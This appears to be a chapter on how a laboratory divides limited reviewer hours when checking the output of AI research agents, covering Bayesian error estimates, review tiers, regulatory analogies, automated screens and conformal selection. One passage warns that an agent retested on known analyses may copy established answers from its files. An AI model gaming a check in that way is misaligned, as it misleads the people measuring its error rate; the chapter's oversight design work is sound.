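A laboratory does not have to wait for a large sample before it makes an estimate. It can start with a rough estimate and revise it after each check, using a Beta distribution. This is a curve over all the possible error rates between 0 and 1, and two numbers, *a* and *b*, determine its shape. They work like counts of wrong and correct results that the laboratory has already seen. The mean is

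*a* / (*a* + *b*).

After *n* checks that find *k* errors, the laboratory adds the number of errors to *a* and the number of correct results to *b*, which gives the new distribution Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*).

Suppose the invented laboratory wants to estimate the error rate of the analyses that guide its next experiments. About 15% of the data-analysis statements in the Kosmos audit were wrong, but the laboratory guesses that its own tasks are more routine, so it starts from 10%. It expresses this guess as Beta(2, 18), which has a mean of 2/20, or 10%, and counts for as much as 20 checks. Reviewers then check 40 results in full and find one error. This changes the distribution to Beta(3, 57), which has a mean of 3/60, or 5%.

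The change affects whether checking is worthwhile. An undetected error in this class wastes about 53 hours. At an error rate of 10%, a full check that catches every error takes four hours and saves 5.3 on average. At 5% it saves only about 2.7 hours, so checking every such result in full would take more time than it saves.

The laboratory could still be wrong about this. According to its distribution, the chance that the true rate is above the 7.5% threshold fell from about 58% before the 40 checks to about 17% after them. The conclusion also depends on the starting guess. If the laboratory had been much more confident in its 10% estimate and started from Beta(20, 180), the same checks would have lowered the mean only to 8.75%, which is still above the threshold.

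The calculation treats the 40 checks as independent. If 30 of the results came from the same script, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to 30. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers caught every error and that the checked results are typical of the class. More formal bounds on the error rate need the same assumptions.

### When the model changes

The 40 checks measured how often the agent that produced those results was wrong. A new model version may make fewer errors or different ones, and the old checks can't show which. They are still useful because the data, the tasks and much of the pipeline stay the same, but giving them full weight would make the laboratory slow to notice a problem with the new version.

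A compromise is to multiply both numbers in the Beta distribution by a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.25, Beta(3, 57) becomes Beta(0.75, 14.25). The mean is still 5%, but the record now counts as 15 results instead of 60. The chance that the true rate is above 15% rises from about 0.4% to about 6%.

New checks then change the estimate faster. If the next ten full checks find two errors, the mean rises to 11% (2.75/25), and full checks are worthwhile again. If the laboratory had kept the old record at full weight, the mean would have risen only to 7.1% (5/70), and the laboratory would still have judged full checks not worthwhile.

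The laboratory can test the new version before choosing a weight, since no formula gives the right one. It can rerun the 40 analyses whose answers its reviewers have already established, using the same data, and look only at the cases where the conclusions differ. This takes far less time than 40 new checks. If the new version does about as well as the old one, a weight closer to 1 is reasonable, but if it gets several wrong, the laboratory should rely mostly on new checks. The established answers must be kept out of the agent's files during this test, because the agent may copy them. The same procedure works after a change to the agent's instructions or tools, which can alter the error rate even when the model stays the same.

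## Setting the tiers and dividing the reviewers' hours

Once a laboratory has rated the stakes of its results and estimated how often they are wrong, it has to decide how thoroughly to check each one. It can sort the results into tiers and check every result in a tier to the same depth, so that it makes one decision per tier instead of 600 a month.

### Three tiers and four triggers

*Position* (Mo, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes three tiers of checking for the output of AI research agents. In the lowest tier, software checks results for consistency, correct format and basic statistical errors. In the middle tier, people inspect a random sample and anything flagged as suspicious. In the highest tier, people fully review high-stakes claims.

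Mo also wants agents to stop at checkpoints and wait for a person. An agent would stop when a project enters a new stage, such as when it moves from exploring data to testing a hypothesis. It would also stop when its confidence falls below a set level, when it has used a set amount of computing time or run a set number of experiments, or when its output departs from the expected pattern.

These triggers help because a result's tier can become out of date. Stopping at each new stage lets the laboratory re-rate an exploratory result before anyone relies on it. A limit on computing time interrupts long projects, which tend to go wrong more often than short ones. The confidence trigger is less dependable. Low confidence is a good reason to add a check, but an agent can also be confident and wrong, so high confidence is a poor reason to skip one. Mo cites research that found errors in high-confidence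 predictions from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

Mo uses the term "trust calibration" for giving an agent lighter review in a field where people have checked it extensively and heavier review on unfamiliar work. The laboratory can base these decisions on its own error record.

Mo's proposal does not set a threshold for how high the stakes must be to require a full review. Nor does Mo say what a laboratory should do when it has more high-stakes claims than its reviewers can handle. Mo acknowledges that tiers could create bureaucratic bottlenecks, and that researchers may avoid exploratory work if they expect people to scrutinise unfinished ideas.

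### How drug and device manufacturers set their tiers

Manufacturers of drugs and medical devices have to show that their factory software works, and they too test more thoroughly where the risk is higher. The FDA's current guidance for device manufacturers is *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), a final version issued on 3 February to replace one from September 2025. It is not binding, and it covers production and quality-management software, including AI tools, but not research.

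The FDA sorts software functions into two classes. A function has a high process risk if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. All other functions are "not high process risk", although a company may distinguish moderate from low risks among them. Companies have to consider any reasonably foreseeable failure, even an unlikely one such as a power cut, so the class depends mostly on the consequences of a failure rather than its likelihood.

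In one of the FDA's examples, software orders materials and sends them to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate, because that person should catch a wrong delivery. If the software also does the checking, the risk is high.

A function's risk class guides the choice of test. In scripted testing, someone writes the test cases in advance, and the most rigorous form includes each step and the expected result. In unscripted testing, the tester decides what to try along the way. The FDA suggests that companies consider scripted tests, or a mixture, for high-risk functions and unscripted tests for the rest, but it allows exceptions in both cases.

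Error guessing, an unscripted testing method, would suit a laboratory's spot checks. The tester looks for faults that similar software has had before. A laboratory that records its agent's mistakes could give reviewers a short list of mistakes to look for, such as swapped sample labels or dropped patients. Reviewers need to open the code as well as the write-up. Mo cites a study of two AI research systems in which faults such as test data leaking into training data were easy to miss in the finished paper, and reviewers needed the code and logs to find them.

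The FDA also keeps the paperwork for low-risk software short. Its sample record for a spreadsheet lists the intended use, the reason for the risk rating, the tests, one fault and its repair, the conclusion, the tester's name, and the date. A laboratory could record a spot check the same way in a few lines.

Drug manufacturers often use the *GAMP 5 Guide 2nd Edition* (2022), an industry guide from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE). Two of its lead editors, Wyn and Clark, summarise the changes from the first edition in *What You Need to Know About GAMP® 5 Guide, 2nd Edition* (2023). They say companies should scale their effort to a system's impact, complexity and novelty, and treat the guide's software categories, which run from off-the-shelf products to custom code, as a continuum.

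GAMP 5 thus partly accounts for how likely a fault is, since complex and novel systems fail more often. For mature off-the-shelf products, ISPE advises companies to concentrate on how severe a failure would be, because failure is unlikely. Laboratories can rarely assume that about an agent's analysis, which often runs on custom code that nobody has used before. GAMP 5 rates risks with descriptions such as high, medium and low rather than on a numerical scale, according to GMP Publishing's *Alternative approach to risk assessment of computerised systems*.

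European regulators are writing rules specifically for AI in drug manufacturing. The European Commission and PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, put out a draft of *Annex 22* for consultation in July 2025. It drew about 1,300 comments, according to the EMA (2026). The EMA at first expected a final text by the end of 2026, but the expected date in its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, is early 2027.

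Because a large language model may give different outputs for the same input, the draft would keep such models out of critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. This restriction may change. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 at which the agency sought expert advice on a risk-based approach to generative AI. Brendan Cuddy of the EMA told Cell & Gene (2026) that the drafting group would have to decide whether to judge a model by its impact instead of by whether its output is predictable.

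The clauses on human review may be more useful to a laboratory. A company can test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but it must then define that person's responsibility, monitor how consistently they perform and keep records. Someone may have to review every output, depending on how critical the process is. Research agents are hard to validate in advance, so the same reasoning supports checking each high-stakes result individually. The laboratory then also needs evidence that its reviewers are consistent. The consultant Sachin Bhandari observes in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* that most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

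All these schemes rank work mainly by its consequences, and none gives a formula for dividing a fixed number of hours. Manufacturers need such a formula less, because a company without the staff to test a high-risk function can delay using it. But a laboratory with 600 results a month and 240 hours to check them has to compare the value of different checks.

### When a check saves more than it costs

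A check saves time only if an error is present, the reviewer catches it, and the error would otherwise have done damage. On average, it therefore pays when

error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of the check.

The catch rate is the share of errors that a check finds, and the loss is the cost *D* from the earlier ratings.

The invented laboratory applies this rule to its three classes of results. It assumes an error rate of 10% in each class, close to its latest estimate of 11% for the results that guide experiments. It also assumes that a full check catches 80% of errors and a spot check catches 30%.

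It puts the average loss from an undetected error at 5,000 hours for a paper or major decision, 200 hours for a choice of experiment and 10 hours for exploration. These averages are higher than the losses for the three individual results it rated earlier (745, 53 and 1.7 hours), because a few very costly errors can raise a class average far above the typical loss. The figure for papers now also includes time lost by other research groups.

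| What the result is for | Loss from an undetected error | Saved by a full check (4 hours) | Saved by a spot check (0.5 hours) | Extra saved by upgrading from spot to full (3.5 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paper or a major decision | 5,000 | 400 | 150 | 250 |
| Choosing the next experiments | 200 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Exploration | 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For a choice of experiment, a full check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 200 = 16 hours. The last column assumes that the half hour already spent on a spot check counts towards the full check.

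If reviewers' time were unlimited, the rule alone would set the boundaries between tiers. At an error rate of 10%, a spot check saves more time than it takes, on average, once the loss from an error exceeds about 17 hours (0.5 divided by 0.03). A full check does so above 50 hours, but a spot check has the larger net saving up to 70 hours. The laboratory would therefore leave results unchecked when the loss is below 17 hours, spot-check them when it is between 17 and 70, and fully check the rest.

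By this rule, the one choice of experiment rated at 53 hours should get a spot check. A full check takes four hours and would save about 4.2 hours, while a spot check takes half an hour and would save 1.6 hours.

The rule is unsuitable when an error could injure someone. A laboratory should not weigh a patient's safety against a reviewer's time, so any result that could affect a patient should get a full check regardless of the calculation. The manufacturing schemes are a better model for those cases.

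### Ranking the uses of an hour

The laboratory does not have enough hours for every check that would save more time than it takes, so it has to rank the possible checks by hours saved per hour spent.

Spot checks rank surprisingly high. For a choice of experiment, a spot check saves 12 hours per hour spent (6 divided by 0.5), while a full check saves only 4 (16 divided by 4). A reviewer doing spot checks finds fewer errors in each result but can check eight times as many in the same time. The laboratory should therefore spot-check all 80 of these results before fully checking any. After that, upgrading one to a full check saves about 2.9 hours per extra hour spent (10 divided by 3.5).

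For papers and major decisions, even upgrading to a full check saves about 71 hours per hour spent, far more than any check of an experiment, so all 20 of these results should get one. Exploratory results rank last. Spot-checking them saves 0.6 hours per hour spent and a full check saves 0.2, so both lose time.

### Why a few exploratory results still need a check

So far the calculation has treated every error as separate. But the 500 exploratory results come from the same agent and often reuse the same scripts, so a single bug can spoil many of them. A reviewer who finds a shared fault in one result can prevent the losses from all the others it affects.

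Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a shared fault spoils half of the exploratory results. At 10 hours each, the 250 spoiled results would cost 2,500 hours. A reviewer who picks one exploratory result at random and checks it in full has a 50% chance of picking a spoiled one and then an 80% chance of finding the error, so one check detects the fault 40% of the time. The chance that five such checks all miss it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Five checks therefore detect the fault about 92% of the time, and the average saving is

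0.05 × 0.92 × 2,500 ≈ 115 hours a month

for 20 hours of work. That is about 5.8 hours saved per hour spent, which puts these five checks ahead of the upgrades for experiments.

The estimate of 115 hours saved is optimistic. It assumes that the reviewer realises the error affects other results, and that the laboratory finds and repairs all of those results without any effort, before anyone loses time. Reviewers will also have to investigate errors that turn out to be isolated. With an ordinary error rate of 10%, five full checks find at least one error in about a third of the months without a shared fault.

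The reviewer has to choose the five results at random, because five from the same project may miss a fault that affects all the others. Finding no errors in the five would be only weak evidence that the other 495 are right. The checks are meant to detect a fault that affects a large part of the class.

### The monthly plan

The invented laboratory can now divide its 240 hours.

| Check | Number | Hours spent | Expected hours saved | Saved per hour spent |
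|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full checks of results for papers and major decisions | 20 | 80 | 8,000 | 100 |
| Spot checks of results that guide experiments | 80 | 40 | 480 | 12 |
| Random full checks of exploratory results | 5 | 20 | 115 | 5.8 |
| Upgrades from spot to full for results that guide experiments | 28 | 98 | 280 | 2.9 |
| Total | | 238 | 8,875 | 37 |

The two remaining hours are not enough for another upgrade. Reviewers fully check 53 results and spot-check another 52. They leave 495 exploratory results unchecked, apart from any automated tests.

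If the laboratory instead spent all its time spot-checking randomly chosen results, it could check 480 of the 600 and save about 2,900 hours, a third as much. If it did only full checks, starting with the most important results, it would save 8,640 hours. Most of the benefit therefore comes from checking the top 20 results in full, and the finer decisions add 235 hours.

A strict ranking would change the plan slightly, because each additional random check saves less time than the one before. The first saves 50 hours on average, the fourth 11 and the fifth about 6. Replacing the fifth with one more upgrade would save roughly three more hours a month. But this gain is much smaller than the uncertainty created by the 5% guess, and the random checks also help the laboratory estimate the error rate for exploratory results.

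Allowing more than one full check per result would make a bigger difference. Two of the 20 most important results are wrong in an average month, and a single full check misses 20% of errors. If a second reviewer caught 80% of the errors that the first had missed, the second check would save another 80 hours for four hours' work. The real catch rate would probably be lower, because the remaining errors are hard to spot. But even at a catch rate of 12%, a second check would save more per hour than an upgrade. When one of the 20 results is about to go into a paper, the laboratory should consider moving hours from upgrades to a second check.

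The 28 upgrades should go to the experiments with the highest stakes, such as those that would use up an irreplaceable sample, and to results that looked doubtful in the spot check. Upgrading the other 52 would take another 182 hours and save 520 hours. A laboratory in this position has good reason to hire another reviewer or ask its agents to do less.

### Choosing which studies to replicate

Scientists who repeat published experiments have a similar problem, since they can replicate only a small share of the literature. In *Deciding What to Replicate*, Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2023) propose choosing studies by replication value, the most that scientists could expect to gain by repeating a study. This value depends on how valuable certainty about the claim would be and how uncertain the claim is given the current evidence.

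Replication value resembles the product of loss and error rate in the laboratory's rule. It is a maximum because a replication may not settle the question, just as a check may miss an error. The laboratory's rule accounts for missed errors through the catch rate, then compares the saving with the cost of the check. The catch rate and the cost matter when choosing between different kinds of check. If the laboratory had ranked its results by loss and error rate alone, it would have known which results mattered most, but not that 80 spot checks should come before the first upgrade.

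The two approaches also differ when a claim is very likely to be wrong. Isager and colleagues look at uncertainty, which is low for a claim that almost everyone expects to fail. The break-even rule gives such a claim a high priority because it assumes the laboratory will use the result unless a check finds an error. If 90% of a class of results were wrong, however, the laboratory should repair the pipeline instead of checking each result.

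Isager and colleagues have also worked on a quick way to estimate replication value, using citations to approximate a study's value and sample size to approximate the uncertainty. Similarly, a laboratory with no time to estimate losses could count how many later analyses use a result and how many results of the same kind its reviewers have already checked. These counts can mislead, since a new result has no later analyses yet, but the laboratory can collect them automatically.

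### When the losses are guesses

The invented laboratory is guessing that it would lose 5,000 hours to a wrong paper. The plan is useful only if it still works when such guesses are wrong, so the laboratory should change them one at a time and see whether the allocation changes.

The division of hours hardly depends on the figure for papers. If the true loss were 500 hours instead of 5,000, upgrading a spot check to a full one would still save about seven hours per hour of checking, and all 20 results would still get a full check. The figure for exploration could also be well off without changing the division. Spot checks of exploratory results would not save more per hour than the upgrades for experiments until the loss reached about 48 hours, nearly five times the guess.

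The plan is more sensitive to the loss from a badly chosen experiment. If that loss is below 70 hours instead of 200, the upgrades take more time than they save, and the laboratory should use those 98 hours for something else. Similarly, with a loss of 200 hours, an upgrade saves time overall only if more than 3.5% of these results are wrong.

The value of the random checks depends on the chance of a shared fault. At 5% a month, the laboratory would expect one every 20 months. At 2.5%, the five checks would save about as much per hour as the upgrades, and below that the upgrades would save more. A new laboratory can't know the chance and has to guess, but it can revise its guess after a year or two of records.

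The least certain number may be the 30% catch rate for spot checks. If spot checks caught only 10% of errors, they would save no more per hour than full checks, and the laboratory would have no reason to start with 80 of them. It can measure the rate from its upgrades, since each gets a spot check and then a full check. It should choose some upgrades at random, because upgrading only results that looked doubtful would make spot checks seem better than they are. The measurement will take time because, at an error rate of 10%, each month's 28 upgrades contain about three errors, and the full checks will find only about two.

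### The incentive to label work as low-risk

The calculations assume that every result is in the right class. But the scientist who asked for an analysis, and who often knows best what it is for, also wants to use it soon and can avoid waiting for a reviewer by calling it exploratory. Mo suggests that genuinely exploratory work may need exemptions from some requirements. This is reasonable, but it makes the label more attractive.

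One wrong label can undo much of the plan's benefit. If a scientist labels a paper's main finding as exploratory, the reviewers save four hours, but the laboratory loses an expected saving of 400. That is more than three times what the five random checks save in a month. Those checks are unlikely to catch the error, because they have only about a 1% chance of including any particular exploratory result.

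Mislabelling can be accidental. People may use a result for a new purpose after it has been labelled, or a scientist may split a large question into ten small analyses that each look minor. Software can also get the label wrong. Bhandari describes a drug manufacturer whose AI tool rated the seriousness of problems in its factories. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. When the tool did not find familiar words such as "sterile", it rated the problem as low or medium. The quality team approved every rating because each looked plausible on its own. The company noticed the mistake only when it compared several months of ratings by site.

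A laboratory can make the same comparison across its research groups, projects and types of data. If one group labels 98% of its results as exploratory and similar groups label 80%, someone should find out why. The laboratory can also audit the labels, which takes much less time than checking the results. If each label takes five minutes, the two hours left over in the monthly plan are enough to audit 24. If ten of the 500 exploratory results had the wrong label, each monthly audit would have a little under a 40% chance of finding at least one.

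A stronger safeguard is to tie the check to how a result is used rather than how it is labeled. The laboratory could require a record of a full check before a figure goes into a manuscript, and a record of at least a spot check before anyone orders materials for an experiment or sends instructions to a robot. A wrong label would then delay the check but not prevent it. This works only for uses that pass through a controlled step, so it would not stop a scientist from dropping a promising compound after reading an unchecked result.

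A claim that someone will review the result later needs the same scrutiny. In the FDA's example, a qualified person's check lowers the risk of the ordering software from high to intermediate. A scientist could argue that an agent's recommendation needs no separate check because the team will discuss it at Monday's meeting. The laboratory should accept that argument only if someone at the meeting will open the data, and should record that they did.

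The laboratory can also make honest labelling easier. If a spot check takes half an hour but the result waits ten days for a reviewer, scientists have a strong reason to avoid the queue. Promising to finish spot checks within two working days would remove much of that reason without adding reviewers' hours, as long as work arrives fairly evenly over the month.

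## Letting software decide which results a person sees

Under the invented laboratory's monthly plan, 495 exploratory results receive no check apart from any automated tests. Besides finding broken code, an automated test can serve as a screen, which decides whether the laboratory releases a result, rejects it or sends it to a person. A screen takes almost no reviewer time, so the laboratory can run it on every result, but it can make two kinds of mistake. A false release is a wrong result that the screen lets through unchecked, and a false rejection is a correct result that it discards.

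A stricter screen reduces false releases but increases false rejections. The laboratory has to decide which mistake to limit and accept however many of the other kind result.

How strictly the software should screen results depends on how many of them are right. When agents work on an open mathematical problem, perhaps one candidate proof in 20 is valid. Experts will read every proof that passes, so a wrong one wastes some of their time, but discarding the only valid proof could lose a discovery. In routine analysis, most results are right, and the laboratory uses those that pass without further checks. A wrong result that passes can therefore do damage, while holding back a correct one only takes up a reviewer's time.

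### When valid results are rare

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVERIFY, a Stanford University system that screens candidate solutions to open problems. It is designed to reject as many invalid candidates as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of the valid ones, such as 5%. The researchers did not aim for overall accuracy because a screen that rejects everything is 95% accurate when only 5% of candidates are valid.

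The system separates finding errors from judging them:

1. A language model reads the whole solution and lists possible errors. It then splits the solution in two, and each half in two again, and looks for errors in every part with the full solution still in view.
2. The model then receives the proposed errors one at a time. It decides whether each error is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the solution or is minor. It repeats this judgment 16 times per error.
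3. The solution's score is the highest share of "invalidates" votes that any one error received. If the score reaches a threshold, the system rejects the solution.

The split exists because judging a specific objection is easier than searching a long proof for an error. On a set of research-level problems, the model scored a serious error above a minor or imaginary one about 90% of the time. When it judged whole solutions, it scored an invalid one as worse than a valid one only about 68% of the time. The two figures are not fully comparable, because another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which errors were serious, while people labelled the solutions.

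Nie and colleagues compared OSVERIFY with simple voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times. They used mathematical problems with known answers and chose fairly weak models to imitate problems too hard for the model to solve. The table gives the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. For the last column, they also trained the model to judge proposed errors.

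| Test set | Valid solutions | Invalid solutions | Voting | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 50 | 58 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (AI-written solutions) | 37 | 163 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35 | 59 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

A formula converts these rates into experts' work. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are valid, *r* the share of invalid candidates that the screen rejects, and *f* the share of valid candidates that it rejects. The number of reviews for each valid result kept is then

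1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *f*)].

Suppose agents produce 1,000 candidate proofs, of which 50 (5%) are valid. Without a screen, experts review all 1,000, or 20 for each valid proof. A screen that rejects 58% of the invalid candidates and 5% of the valid ones passes 399 invalid proofs and, on average, 47.5 valid ones, so experts review 9.4 candidates for each valid proof kept. If the screen rejected 35.9% of the invalid candidates, the rate for voting, and still rejected 5% of the valid ones, experts would review 13.8.

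The screen saves fewer reviews when more candidates are valid. If half were valid, it would cut the number of reviews per valid proof only from 2 to 1.4. The formula also leaves out the value of the 2.5 valid proofs that the screen discards. Experts still have to read critically, because only about 11% of the proofs that reach them are valid. Lotz and Wenzel point out that people tend to confirm an automated system's decisions instead of questioning them.

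The 58% may be optimistic. For the main results, the researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions they used to measure performance. The test sets are also small. With 35 valid research-level solutions, a 5% limit on false rejections allows only one. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, one false rejection in 35 would be compatible with a true false-rejection rate of up to about 13%.

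In a fairer test, Nie and colleagues set the threshold using 100 other valid solutions to Putnam problems. OSVERIFY then rejected 2 of the 50 valid solutions in Putnam100 and 45 of the 58 invalid ones, while voting rejected none. This is good evidence that the method works on new problems of the same kind, but they did not run such a test on research-level problems or outside mathematics, where an error may be in the data rather than the written argument.

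If a laboratory wants no false rejections, its screen may reject nothing. Under that requirement, OSVERIFY without training rejected none of the invalid Putnam100 solutions, because at least one valid solution received the highest possible score.

### When most results are right

Clinical laboratories have used software to screen routine results for years. A hospital laboratory may run thousands of blood tests a day, and most of the readings are correct. In autoverification, software checks each reading against a set of rules, releases it to the doctor if it passes them all, and otherwise sends it to a specialist.

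One common rule is a range limit, which holds any value outside a set range. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a laboratory that based its ranges on six years of patients' results and reviewed them with hormone specialists. A delta check compares a reading with the same patient's previous one. For HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, the laboratory in *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* held any result that had changed by more than 8.5%. Other rules respond to instrument flags, such as a warning about a clotted sample. If the analyser gives unstable readings on control samples, the software stops releasing patients' results.

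These rules typically release about four results in five. The HbA1c laboratory tried four versions, which released between 78.8% and 83.7%. In *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, the monthly pass rates for each of four blood-clotting tests were between 91% and 96%, but only 79% of samples passed all four. An agent's analysis that contains many numbers would likewise pass less often than any single number in it. If 20 independent rules each wrongly held 2% of correct analyses, about a third of the correct analyses would go to a person.

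The College of American Pathologists and the ISO 15189 standard both require laboratories to test an autoverification system before using it, according to *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021). A Chinese standard from 2018 calls for at least three months of validation, 50,000 reports, or both, followed by a smaller check every year.

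Jin and colleagues describe how the Kingmed laboratories in China do this. Staff first confirm that each rule works as intended. Of 833 rules for 30 tests, they deleted 51, mostly because of human mistakes such as a capital letter in the wrong place. They then confirm that the rules together cover everything a reviewer would notice. Six of the 30 tests needed new or different rules. The software releases reports for a test only after a set number, such as 3,000, have passed both the rules and a human reviewer. If a reviewer changes a result that passed because a rule was wrong or missing, the count returns to zero and automatic release stops.

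For hepatitis B tests, this validation took 275 hours, including 240 that staff spent reviewing reports. Kingmed has since released more than 3.5 million reports automatically without a complaint from a doctor. The lack of complaints is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a doctor may not notice a wrong value that looks plausible.

A research laboratory can write similar rules for its agents. A range rule could hold an analysis for review if it reports more patients than the data file contains. A delta check could hold one that disagrees with last month's estimate of the same quantity. A warning in the log that a calculation did not converge is the equivalent of an instrument flag. For quality control, the agent could analyse a dataset with a known answer alongside each batch. Lotz and Wenzel note that if the agent writes such tests itself, a person still has to decide whether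 they test the right thing. The rules are better at finding swapped labels than unjustified conclusions, because a wrong interpretation can rest on ordinary numbers.

Suppose the invented laboratory screens its 500 exploratory results, 50 of which are wrong. The rules hold 60% of the wrong results and 15% of the correct ones. They release about 402 results, or 80%, and 20 of these are wrong. The error rate among released results is therefore 5%, down from 10% before screening.

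Spot-checking the other 98 results would take 49 hours and, with a 30% catch rate, save about 90 hours. That is 1.8 hours saved per hour spent, three times as much as spot-checking exploratory results at random, but less than the 2.9 hours saved by upgrading checks of experiments. If reviewers could tell where to look from the rule that held each result, and this doubled their catch rate, spot checks would save about 3.7 hours per hour spent. Otherwise the laboratory should rerun or set aside the held results and keep its reviewers checking experiments.

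### Guaranteeing an error rate among released results

Experts choose autoverification rules from experience, and the rules do not guarantee any particular error rate. With conformal selection, a statistical method, the laboratory sets a limit *q*, and on average no more than that share of the selected results will be wrong. Jin and Candès (2022) developed the method in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* for choosing promising candidates from a large pool, such as compounds that might become drugs.

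Limiting a model's overall error rate does not limit the error rate among the results it selects. Jin and Candès show this with a model that predicts which molecules are active against HIV. About 3% of the molecules are active. A standard method met its guarantee of being right for 90% of all molecules, but around 80% of the ones it picked as active were inactive. It met the guarantee because it gave no definite answer for most molecules, and those counted as correct. Even when the method was right for 99% of molecules overall, more than 35% of its picks were wrong.

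For a laboratory, conformal selection would work as follows:

1. Reviewers check *n* randomly chosen results in full and record which are wrong.
2. A scoring rule gives a score to each of these results and to each of *m* new ones. A higher score should mean that the result is more likely to be right. The laboratory has to settle the rule beforehand, using other data.
3. For each new result, the laboratory counts the wrong results from step 1 that scored at least as high. It adds one and divides by *n* + 1. The answer, called a conformal p-value, is small if few wrong results scored so well.
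4. The laboratory ranks the new results from the smallest p-value to the largest. It finds the largest number *k* for which the *k*th p-value is no more than *qk*/*m*, releases the first *k* results and sends the rest to a person.

Suppose the invented laboratory has checked 199 results, has 100 new ones and sets *q* at 5%. Five of the wrong checked results score at least as high as the 60th new result, so its p-value is 6/200, or 0.03. The limit for *k* = 60 is 0.05 × 60/100, which is also 0.03. If no larger *k* qualifies, the laboratory releases 60 results and holds 40. A p-value of 0.03 corresponds to about three wrong results in 100, and three is 5% of the 60 released.

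The method needs many checked results. If the invented laboratory had checked only 19, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/20, and the laboratory could release either all 100 new results or none. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applied the method to language models that answered trivia questions and wrote chest X-ray reports, and found that a few hundred checked cases were enough. At four hours each, 300 full checks would take all of the laboratory's reviewer hours for five months.

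The laboratory also can't tell from a guarantee how many results it will be able to release. With a 5% limit, Gui and colleagues could release about half of the correct trivia answers from one model, Llama 2, but almost none from a weaker one, OPT. Both models are several years old, and a stronger model should allow more releases, as long as the score still separates right answers from wrong ones.

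The guarantee requires the checked results and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning they must be like random draws from the same pool. If reviewers checked gene-activity analyses and the agent now runs survival analyses, the condition fails. It also fails if a bug enters a shared script after the checks, or if the model version changes, because Gui and colleagues treat the model as fixed. The calculation will still produce a list of results to release, without any warning that the 5% limit no longer holds.

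Conformal selection can also limit mistaken discards if its target is reversed, as Jin and Candès suggest. It then limits the share of good candidates among those it screens out, whereas OSVERIFY limits the share of all good candidates that it rejects. If 50 of 1,000 proofs are valid, a laboratory could discard all 1,000 and only 5% of the discarded proofs would be valid. This would meet a 5% limit of the first kind but break a 5% limit of the second, because every valid proof would be lost.

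### Guaranteeing a whole batch

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a related method that avoids the problem of old calibration data by taking a new sample from every batch. The method is for labelling large datasets, for example marking whether each of several thousand news items contains misinformation. The user chooses an error limit and a probability. If these are 5% and 95%, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the labels in the finished dataset will be wrong.

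The AI model first labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score. Experts then label a random sample of the items. The method uses this sample to calculate a cautious upper estimate of the errors that would remain if the AI's labels were kept for every item up to a given score. It finds the lowest score at which this estimate exceeds the limit. Experts label every item at or above that score, and the rest keep their AI labels.

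Because the sample comes from the batch itself, the guarantee holds for any model and any data, provided the experts are right. But when Nie and colleagues re-examined the Hard2Verify solutions, they found that 5 of the 42 that experts had marked as valid were invalid. The guarantee also covers only that batch, so the next one needs a new sample.

The 5% error limit applies to the whole batch, including the results that experts checked. Suppose a batch has 500 results and experts check 250 of them. The limit allows 25 errors, which could all be among the 250 unchecked results, giving those an error rate of 10%. A laboratory that cares about the unchecked results should set a lower limit or use conformal selection, which limits the error rate among the released results.

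In tests with a 5% limit, the method saved experts from labelling between 14% and 60% of the items. The saving was smallest for judging the political bias of news articles, where GPT-4o's labels were wrong 38% of the time, and largest for recognising objects in photographs. Experts can label such items much faster than they can re-derive an analysis. In the invented laboratory, fully checking a sample of just 60 exploratory results would take reviewers all 240 hours. The method therefore suits large sets of small judgments, such as an agent's classification of 10,000 cell images, better than 500 separate analyses.

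### Signals about a single result

All these methods work better with a score that separates right results from wrong ones. The easiest signal to get is the model's own confidence, but it is unreliable without calibration. Gui and colleagues tested two models by releasing every answer that the model rated as likely enough to be correct. The share of wrong answers exceeded the limit for both, and the stronger model seemed more overconfident.

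Candès and colleagues found that a fixed uncertainty cut-off can be too loose for one task and too strict for another. When they accepted every GPT-4o label with a reported uncertainty below 10%, the finished dataset had 3% errors for political bias but 10% for attitudes to global warming. A 5% cut-off kept errors low on the misinformation task but saved less than 3% of the experts' work.

Agreement between repeated runs is often a better sign that a result is correct than the model's own rating of it. Gui and colleagues had a model generate 20 answers to each trivia question. The best predictors of a correct answer measured how many words the answers had in common, and the model's rating of its own answer was among the worst. For an analysis, the laboratory should compare the conclusions and main numbers of separate runs, since two runs can describe different findings in similar words.

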